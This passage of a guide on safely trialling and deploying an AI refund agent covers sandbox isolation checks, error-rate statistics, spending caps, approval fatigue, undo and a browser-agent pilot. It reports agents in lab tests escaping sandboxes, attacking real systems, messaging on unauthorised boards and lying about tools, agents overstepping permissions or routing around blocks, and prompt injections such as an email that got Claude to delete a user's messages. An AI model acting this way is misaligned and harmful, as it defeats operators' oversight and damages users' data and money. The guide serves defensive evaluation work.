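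These tests differ greatly from a refund trial because the agents were told to attack something and ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT setup could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such a test by a factor of more than 100. A retailer is more likely to repeat Anthropic's mistake of leaving a connection open. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout notes that the agents' instructions set one boundary while the technology enforced another.

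Anthropic's instructions may have made the problem worse. They told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude often assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. The retailer can give its agent such a list without mentioning a test, to avoid giving the agent a false sense of safety or an obvious hint that it is being evaluated.

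Tasks that an agent cannot complete are another danger. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. OpenAI concluded that agents' reluctance to give up was a key cause of the incident. In the retailer's copy, a broken payment stand-in could make every refund impossible, and the agent might then try to issue store credit or use another login. The retailer should check that every test case has a permitted way to finish, even if that only means passing the request to staff.

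### Testing the isolation before and during the run

A team that calls its copy isolated is making a claim that it can test. Anthropic believes that checking every internet connection before its tests, and monitoring the logs in real time, would have revealed its problem sooner. For the retailer, the checks might be:

| Claim | Test before the run | What to watch during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Try to open a harmless page that the retailer hosts outside | Every outgoing connection attempt, including blocked ones |
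| The agent's credentials fail on live systems | Try each one there and confirm that the system refuses it | Any attempt to use a test credential on a live system |
| No email reaches a customer | Send a message to an employee's normal address and check that only the test mailbox receives it | The live mail server's log |
| No real money moves | Pay $1 in the copy and check the live payment account | Live payments that match refunds in the copy |
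| The agent sees no real personal data | Search the copy for 20 known customers | Real names in the agent's logs |

These tests should run on the machine where the agent will work, with the agent's own permissions, because an engineer's laptop may be subject to different network rules. They should include the services the agent is allowed to use, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one of those. If an outside firm runs the environment, the contract should name the person who checks its connections, because otherwise each company may assume the other has checked them.

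Reading a sample of logs afterwards is unlikely to catch a rare escape. If Anthropic had examined 1,000 of its 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. Software can check every connection in every run while there is still time to intervene.

OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

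An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the test did not need to stop. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and agents had already found a new way onto the internet. A team should therefore test isolation before the first run and again after every repair.

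Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the company later paused some of its training and made changes including stronger sandboxes, fewer privileges and continuous security testing. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The retailer could use a much shorter limit, or have software stop the agent at the first unexpected connection. The retailer's staff are still handling every real request at this stage, so a false alarm delays the trial but doesn't affect customers.

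## How many clean cases justify the next step

After a replay, a shadow run or a trial in an isolated copy, the retailer has a set of reviewed cases and a count of the severe errors in them. A count of zero can mean that the agent is very reliable, or that it handled too few cases for a severe error to show up. The number of clean cases the retailer needs depends mostly on how rare severe errors have to be.

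### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes a severe error in a share *p* of requests, and an error in one request makes an error in another no more or less likely. The agent gets through one request safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* requests with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A long clean run is therefore unlikely if *p* is high. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, and call the highest remaining rate the 95% upper bound. To find it, set the probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

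*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 20 cases with no severe errors, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the agent's severe error rate. At full volume, an agent with that rate would make about 280 severe errors a day.

The table shows what the retailer would need for stricter limits, at 2,000 requests a day, 5 minutes per review and $36 an hour:

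| Upper bound on severe errors | Clean cases needed | Days of all traffic | Reviewer-hours | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under 1 | 25 | $900 |
| 1 in 667 (break-even) | 1,997 | 1 | 166 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the threshold) | 2,995 | 1.5 | 250 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15 | 2,500 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 150 | 25,000 | $900,000 |

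The retailer can realistically test its threshold of 1 in 1,000, since 250 hours is about six weeks' work for one reviewer. For a rarer and more expensive error, it might want the threshold in the last row. The agent saves $3 per request, so a data leak that cost $300,000 would wipe out the savings if it happened once in 100,000 requests. Few retailers would spend 150 days and $900,000 to rule out that error rate by counting clean cases. Having software block the action that causes such an error makes more sense.

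A 95% bound means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

### When the agent makes an error

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes one severe error in 5,000 requests is five times better than the threshold requires, but has only a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without one. The retailer can give it a better chance by reviewing more cases and allowing an error or two:

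| Severe errors allowed | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Reviewer-hours | Chance that an agent at 1 in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 250 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,744 | 395 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,296 | 525 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,754 | 646 | 93% |

These tests count all of the agent's severe errors, but the retailer's threshold covers only errors beyond those staff would make. If staff make one severe error in 1,000 requests, an agent with the same error rate would pass any one of these tests only 5% of the time. In that case, the retailer would have to grade the agent and the staff on the same requests and compare their error rates. The retailer would need roughly 12,400 requests, with two decisions to grade in each, to have an 80% chance of showing that such an agent adds fewer than one severe error in 1,000 requests, assuming that the agent and the staff err on different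 requests.

### Checking the results early

The retailer has to choose a row of the table before the trial. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean cases, finds one error, and decides to continue to 4,744. An agent exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the retailer is willing to extend the trial a second time, to 6,296 cases, the probability rises to 9.4%.

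Restarting the count after a failed hard gate causes a similar problem. If the repairs do nothing, each new attempt gives an agent at the limit another 5% chance of passing, which adds up to a 23% chance over five attempts. The retailer should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

Sequential tests solve the problem of early checks by allowing the team to look after every case. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, traces them to Abraham Wald's work on quality control. A modern version works like a bet. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. If it designs the bet for an agent that errs once in 5,000 cases, the rules are:

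- After a clean case, multiply the stake by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008.
- After a severe error, multiply it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2.
- If the stake reaches $20, pass the agent.

If the claim is true, the bet is at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however often the retailer checks. The agent passes after 3,743 clean cases, 748 more than in the fixed test, and each severe error adds about 2,010 cases. An agent with a true severe error rate of 1 in 5,000 would need about 6,300 cases on average. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies such bets to systems of several agents, proves that the best-tuned bet is the same as Wald's test.

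Some sequential methods are a poor choice for rare errors. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error that is valid at every sample size at once:

√[ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

Here *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong, such as 0.05. With no errors, the margin falls to 10% after about 300 cases, but reaches 1 in 1,000 only after about 3.4 million. The retailer would need more than four years of traffic to pass an agent that it could pass in two days using the bet.

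A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated belief about the error rate and updates it with each result. *Knowing When to Stop* argues that the conclusions of such an analysis stay valid whatever rule ended the trial, because they depend only on the starting belief and the data. But the retailer would have to defend that starting belief, and a Bayesian result does not by itself limit how often bad agents pass.

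### Related cases

All the figures so far hold only if the cases are independent, but refund requests often come in groups. One fraud ring may send ten similar claims, or ten customers may return the same faulty model of kettle. If the agent handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so they add little evidence.

Suppose the cases come in clusters of 10, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2 (0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means all ten succeed or fail together). The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the cluster size and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the divisor is 2.8, so 3,000 cases count as only about 1,070 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 1 in 357, which is worse than break-even, and the retailer would need almost 8,400 clean cases to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

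The retailer cannot estimate the correlation from a clean trial, because every outcome is the same. It could use past staff errors instead, or review only one case from each cluster. It should also count requests, not tool calls. If the agent makes five calls per request, 3,000 correct calls are only 600 cases.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for agents that work with files and other office tools, groups related cases by which of its 76 source tasks they came from. It draws groups at random 5,000 times and measures how much the results vary. This works when there are some failures to count. If a trial had no errors, every draw would show zero errors and the result would look certain.

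*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that a bet doesn't require independent cases, because it tests a claim about the risk in the next case given everything that has happened so far. But an agent with long safe stretches and a few terrible days could win the bet during a safe stretch even though its average error rate is too high. Whichever test the retailer uses, it should therefore spread the trial over different days and kinds of request.

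An agent's earlier work can also affect later cases. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 ways to speed up a software library, and each accepted change altered the code for the next. The paper offers confidence limits for such a sequence that let the evaluator decide along the way how many measurements to make. A refund agent's cases depend on each other in the same way if it keeps notes between customers. The retailer can avoid this by clearing the agent's memory after each case.

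### Reviewers who miss errors

If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, 2,995 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. The retailer would need 3,744 such cases to support the 1 in 1,000 bound.

The retailer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors, but it has to plant enough of them. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted errors may still miss up to 14% of real ones, by the same calculation as before. Allowing for that raises the requirement to about 3,480 cases. Since the retailer now relies on two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, its overall confidence could be as low as 90%.

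Reviewers can also report severe errors that didn't happen. If they do this in one of every 2,000 good cases, even a perfect agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 reviews without a reported severe error. A second person should check each reported error against the written definition before it counts.

Reviewers should also record the type of each error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that triggers safety interventions in a driverless car. It can fail by braking without need or by missing a danger. They showed that a log that doesn't separate these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. The retailer should likewise separate payments to fraudsters from refusals of honest customers.

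Salako and Muhammad assume that judgements about the right answer are credible enough, and they do not model the uncertainty in them. When a claim is refused, nobody sees what paying it would have led to, so the retailer should not treat a reviewer's opinion as a known fact.

### Rare cases and changing inputs

An agent's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases it receives. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write it as a weighted sum:

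error rate = *t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ + …

Each *t* is the share of cases of one type, and each *q* is the error rate for that type.

Suppose 5% of requests are for more than $200. The agent makes a severe error in 1 in 100 of these and in 1 in 5,000 of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0002, or about 1 in 1,450, which meets the threshold. If the share of large requests doubles to 10% before Christmas, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 850 and the same agent no longer meets it.

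A random sample also contains few of the cases that matter most. Only about 150 of 2,995 requests would be large, and even if all 150 were clean, the error rate on large requests could still be 2%. As in a replay, the retailer can use stratified sampling, which means oversampling large requests and then weighting the results by each type's share of real traffic. If reviewers find 10 severe errors in 1,000 large requests and none in 1,000 small ones, the raw rate is 1 in 200, but the weighted estimate is 1 in 2,000.

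That estimate still leaves much uncertainty about small requests, where the error rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 even after a thousand clean cases. Oversampling large requests saves work only if the retailer has another reason to trust the agent with small ones. For severe financial errors, the payment software may provide that reason. If it blocks repeated refunds and refunds above the order's value, a mistake on a small order cannot cost more than $200.

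The retailer then only has to show that the rate among large requests is at most 2%, because 2% of 5% is 1 in 1,000. That takes 149 clean large requests and about 12 hours of review, instead of 2,995 mixed requests and 250 hours. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 15,000 large requests. Review time falls from 25,000 hours to 1,250, but the trial still takes 150 days of live traffic, because only 100 large requests arrive each day. Replaying past cases could shorten the wait, but the results would have the weaknesses of replay.

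*CUBICS* (2026) applies the same idea to driving by estimating failure probabilities separately for different situations. A team can also choose each new case based on earlier results, but ordinary confidence intervals may then no longer be valid. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develop methods that choose cases this way and still give valid results when a team checks them repeatedly.

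### What survives a model change

Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, 60 days after Anthropic released Opus 5. At that pace, two new models could come out during a 150-day trial. The retailer may be able to keep using the older model, but suppliers eventually withdraw models, and a newer one may be better or cheaper.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao report that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, so any change would rule out all the old evidence. They consider this too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. That argument is weaker for language models. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools at more than three times the rate of GPT-5.2.

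Even a strong belief that the new model is better provides little protection in the worst case. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure rate *p* and an assessor who is confident to degree *c* that its replacement is no worse. The expected failure rate of the new system can then be as high as

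1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

If the old agent erred once in 5,000 requests and the retailer is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the formula gives an error probability of about 1 in 98. Almost all of that comes from the 1% chance that the new agent is worse, because the formula assumes that a worse agent might fail every time. That assumption is extremely pessimistic, but a modest number of tests on the new agent would rule out the most extreme possibilities.

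They also found that an assessor who is certain of an improvement can still be too optimistic. Suppose the old agent's error rate was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. A hundred clean cases would all but rule out the higher rate, leaving an expected rate of about 1 in 79,000. With the new model, the higher possible rate falls to 1 in 200 and the lower one stays the same. A hundred clean cases can't rule out 1 in 200, so the expected rate is about 1 in 530. A retailer that reused its beliefs about the old agent would therefore underestimate the new agent's error rate.

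Some evidence still applies after a model change, including the staff's error rate, the reviewers' catch rate and the payment software's limits. The retailer can also run the new model on the 3,000 cases that reviewers have already graded. If it proposes the same payment, record change and email content in 2,910 of them, the old grades still hold for those cases, and reviewers need only 7.5 hours to check the other 90. The retailer should add new cases each time, because if a team keeps adjusting its agent to the same 3,000 requests, the agent will eventually do well mainly on those.

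Adding a safeguard is different from replacing the model. Salako, Strigini and Zhao note that if a new check can only stop unsafe actions, the new system should fail only where the old one also failed, so evidence from before the change remains a conservative guide to the new system's safety. This may not hold for an agent, which may respond to a blocked payment by trying something else, such as issuing store credit. The retailer should test what the agent does after the new check stops it.

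### Aircraft, driverless cars and the limits of a clean record

Engineers ran into these limits long before AI agents. The rules for civil aircraft required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software met such a requirement. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer began with no useful belief about its reliability, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

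*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Engineers would have to observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. By the same formula, a refund agent with 2,995 clean cases has a 60% chance of completing its first full day of 2,000 requests without a severe error. It would need 38,000 clean cases to raise that chance to 95%.

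Testing and repairing software brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers tested almost twelve times as long to get from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones.

A developer's good record adds only a little confidence in its next system. If a developer's first eight systems all met their targets and the ninth is similar, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its target.

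*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

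Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths before the rate could be estimated to within 20%. The retailer would also need about 96 severe errors for that precision. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to review 96,000 cases, which would take 8,000 hours, so the retailer should settle for an upper bound.

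Kalra and Paddock's figures leave out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that a later analysis cut the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than required. A researcher who co-wrote that analysis says in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims are still hard to prove.

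Bishop and colleagues set the more modest goal of estimating how much longer a system that has run cleanly so far can probably run without a mishap. The operator can then approve a limited amount of further use, collect more evidence and repeat the calculation.

Their method starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90% and the system has a clean record so far, it has at least a 94% chance of staying clean for another period five times as long. The worst case is a faulty system that had about a 70% chance of surviving the first period. In that case, the clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. A faulty system would have about an 83% chance of failing in the longer second period, so the overall chance of failure is 83% of 7%, or about 6%.

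Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system with the same clean record only a 1 in 6 chance of running five times as long again without failure, entirely because the formula starts from a different belief.

An agent reaches its approved amount of operation sooner as its traffic grows. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests cleanly in 50 days at 1% of traffic, and is then approved for five times that number. Those 5,000 requests would take 250 days at 1%, 25 days at 10% and 2.5 days at full volume. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run cleanly for 24 months, which supports another 120 months with the same five vehicles. If ten new vehicles join each month instead, the same evidence covers only 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the covered period from falling below about 15 months.

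The method makes four main assumptions, which fit the retailer's payment software better than its agent:

| Assumption | Payment software that enforces fixed limits | The agent's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The system may well have no dangerous faults | Plausible after careful testing, because the rules are simple | Implausible, since the agent will misjudge some claims |
| Cases are independent and equally risky | Roughly true, apart from outages that affect many payments | Doubtful, because of fraud rings and repeated kinds of mistake |
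| Neither the system nor its use changes | True until someone edits the rules or the payment provider changes its service | Often false, because of new models, new instructions and customers who adapt |
| No mishap has occurred | A reasonable condition for a hard gate | Too strict for an agent that may make one severe error in 1,000 requests |

Bishop and colleagues recognise the first problem and suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. If the retailer believes that its agent errs at most once in 100,000 requests, that rate alone allows a 5% risk of an error over the next 5,000 requests, which might be the most it would accept in total.

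The assumption of independence is easier to relax. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include the assessor's doubts about independence in their calculation of cautious bounds for systems that passed every test.

Changes in use are harder to deal with. The next 10% of requests will probably resemble the first 1% if that 1% comes from a random sample of customers. But if it comes from the retailer's own employees, who rarely commit fraud, their clean record is weak evidence about how everyone else will behave. Bishop and colleagues similarly note that a single test vehicle cannot visit every region where the later fleet will drive.

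They acknowledge that a single mishap leaves no confidence under their method. The retailer can accept that for unauthorised payments, where any failure means the software doesn't work as intended. For errors of judgement, the retailer needs to know how many will occur and what they will cost, so it should use the tests that allow some errors and limit the agent's exposure while collecting cases.

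## Giving the agent limited real authority

Once the refund agent has passed its gates, the retailer can let it pay real customers within limits that keep each mistake small. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *GoEX*. They built software that carries out agents' actions, and argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than a proposed action, especially when the proposal is code. Checking afterwards is safe only if the operator can undo the action or has limited the damage it can do. The user decides how much damage to accept, and might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from a bank account.

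### Spending caps and holds

A spending cap limits the size of a mistake, and a hold gives the retailer time to catch it. For example, the payment software could let the agent refund at most $50 per request and hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money. Larger requests would go to staff.

Now suppose a fraud ring finds a form of words that makes the agent approve any claim, and files 400 false claims a day. If there is no cap, it asks for $500 each time. If there is one, it asks for $50. The retailer's loss then depends on how soon someone notices:

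| Limits in force | Loss if staff notice at the end of the first day | Loss if staff notice after three days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $50 cap | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $50 cap and 24-hour hold | $0 | $40,000 |
| The same, with 1% of requests going to the agent | $0 | About $400 |

If the detection lag is *L* days and the hold lasts *H* days, only the refunds from the first *L* − *H* days are paid out. A hold shorter than the detection lag therefore saves part of the money, and a longer one saves all of it. The retailer should base the hold's length on how quickly its staff have noticed planted errors. It should also measure the hold in working hours, because otherwise a refund approved on Friday evening with a one-day hold would be paid on Saturday evening, before staff return.

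A hold only helps if someone checks the payments during it. Software can compare the day's refunds with a normal day's and alert staff if, for example, claims for one product have tripled. The agent's email should tell the customer that the shop expects to pay by a certain date. If it says the shop has already paid, and staff then cancel the refund, the shop will have avoided a bad payment but told the customer something false.

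Caps fail when mistakes are small and numerous. An agent could also split a $150 refund into three payments of $50. The software should add up payments by order, customer and receiving account, and stop the agent when the day's total reaches a set amount.

A clean record under a $50 cap is weak evidence that the agent will handle larger refunds well. In the earlier example, the agent made severe errors 50 times as often on requests above $200 as on the rest. If the retailer wants to raise the cap, it needs evidence from larger requests, which it can collect by running the agent in shadow mode while staff handle those requests. The cap also doesn't limit the harm from emails, since a message that reveals a customer's address does the same harm whether the refund is $5 or $500.

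### Permitted actions and sites

A permitted list limits an agent to certain actions and sites. Patil and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read emails but not send them. They also suggest giving the model a placeholder instead of a real password or key. The refund agent could ask for a payment "to the card used for this order" without seeing the card number, so no customer could trick it into revealing the number.

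An agent can still do damage using only permitted actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. A refund agent allowed to edit order records might also "tidy up" a customer's other orders. The retailer can prevent this by giving the agent a separate login for each case that works only on the order being refunded and expires when the case closes.

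An agent may try something else when the software blocks an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes this to agents' design.

Lists can also go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed and 5 commercial permission systems, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, the retailer might let the agent refund any item under $50 without requiring a return. If the shop later starts selling $45 gift cards, that rule becomes expensive because customers can get a refund and keep the card.

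### How approval wears off

A person's approval protects the retailer only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. It also estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervised the agent least on the tasks that were hardest to get right.

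Anthropic interprets the gradual change as growing trust. Some of it may only reflect the product's default, since every new user starts with manual approval. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave another explanation, saying they clicked through familiar prompts when tired or short of time.

Later figures support the second explanation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This rate alone proves little, because most commands are safe. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 testers, and the software vendor Hyrax reports that only 143 (13.6%) caught it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

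Suppose the refund agent proposes a severe error in one of every 500 requests. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of these errors would reduce the rate to 1 in 579, still worse than the break-even rate of 1 in 667. A check that caught 89% would reduce it to about 1 in 4,500. Clerks who know refunds well may do better than testers approving computer commands, but the retailer shouldn't assume so. It can plant errors to see how many the clerks catch, and it can time their reviews. If a proper check takes five minutes, clerks who approve a payment every ten seconds aren't doing one.

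The wording of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A clerk likewise needs to see "Pay $48 to the card used for this order; third claim this month" instead of the raw tool call. The retailer should also leave out any "always allow" button. Such buttons reduce fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that they silently widen what the user trusts.

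People may review an agent's requests more carefully if it asks for approval less often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, although a plan is partly a draft that people expect to revise. The retailer could have a supervisor approve one plan, rather than 60 separate payments, to refund all 60 buyers of a faulty kettle, with the list attached. The supervisor will probably read the plan, but a mistake in it would affect all 60 buyers.

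Automatic review also makes mistakes. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's tests the classifier missed 17% of real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. For refunds, fixed rules in the payment software should come first, because they apply every time. A classifier can then screen what the rules allow, and people can review the few cases it flags.

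### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

Some products rely on the agent itself to ask for approval. In July 2025, six months after Operator's preview began, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's web browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and access to users' files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI trained the agent to ask before finalising a purchase, sending an email or otherwise changing something outside the conversation.

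In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about as often as Operator. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, it asked in 100% of cases involving financial transactions or changes to who can open a document, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. The retailer's payment software can enforce approvals along with its other limits, but this is harder for an agent that works on any website, where a purchase may be just another button click.

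The new agent had more powers than Operator but scored worse on some safety tests. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the later of Operator's two models. It resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75%. OpenAI also gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data. It passed all eight, but so few tasks can't rule out a failure rate as high as 31%.

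OpenAI compensated by adding limits around the model. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so an attacker could not extract what was stored there, and allowed the terminal to download only images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites such as email or banking, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI said it might relax these limits as it learned from real use. A retailer that gives its agent a new tool can likewise tighten other limits until it has evidence about the tool.

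### Undo and compensation

Most work on undoing agents' actions builds on the saga pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987. It divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If something goes wrong, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. A refund would look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
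| Pay the refund | Ask the customer or the bank to return the money | The loss, if they refuse |
| Update the order record | Restore the saved version | Conflicts with later edits |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The first email, and whatever the reader did because of it |

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions before the work begins. STRATUS, one of the two computer-service agents with write access mentioned earlier, records the actions it carries out. It then keeps or reverses a group of changes depending on a measure of the problem's severity.

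The retailer should treat any action without a tested compensation as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents software that does the opposite. It logs every tool call before running it and looks up the matching compensation if an error occurs. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool with no matching entry would then count as harmless, and nobody would learn that a message needed correcting. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an approach closer to the one recommended here, in which the operator sorts actions in advance into those it can compensate fully, partly or not at all, and the last kind needs explicit authorisation.

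*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had a rollback mechanism for undoing changes. It recommends linking every effect an agent has on the outside world to the records that justified it. If the retailer discovered 30 false delivery reports in a courier's file, it could use these links to find every refund that relied on them.

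An operator has to restore the agent's own information along with the outside systems. If staff reverse a change to an order but the agent's notes still list it as done, the agent will continue as if the change were in place. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't simply repeat it.

An undo procedure that works in a simple test can still fail in use. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files, databases and Git, a system that stores versions of code. The documented way to undo a saved change in Git did not fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. Undoing a change could also erase later work, as with the restored files described earlier. For example, deleting a database table that the agent had created removed a row that someone else had since added. The retailer should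 therefore test each compensation in its isolated copy, with other people's edits in place.

A sent email cannot truly be undone, because the recipient may already have read it and acted on it. The "undo" button in an email program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in their strictest class, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

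A correction can reduce the harm from a wrong date or amount, but after a leak it may only draw attention to the mistake, so the retailer has to prevent leaks before an email is sent. Its software can fill in the address from the order and insert facts such as the amount into fixed templates. A person can check any email that contains the agent's own text, at least until the retailer knows how often those emails contain errors.

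### The Claude in Chrome rollout

Another way to limit harm is to start with a small group of users who know the risks. Anthropic did this with Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the user's logged-in accounts. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that the pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

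The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. In one test, an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

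Anthropic also applied several of the limits described above to its pilot. Users could choose which sites Claude could use, and by default Claude asked before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. It could not open financial sites or sites in certain other high-risk categories. Anthropic had measured the 11.2% figure in an optional autonomous mode, in which Claude skipped most confirmations.

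In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Simon Willison (2025) thought the product should not exist in this form. He called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anything short of complete protection would be enough. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks, although he praised Anthropic's openness.

The attack success rate in the test supports Willison's view where a wide release is concerned. If all 1,000 pilot users ran autonomous mode and each faced one attack like those in the test, about 112 attacks would succeed. With a million users, about 112,000 would. A small pilot with confirmations on exposes far fewer people, and Anthropic argued that it needed real use to find attacks missing from its own tests. But Willison's point about users applies to the pilot too, and the later figures on approval habits support it.

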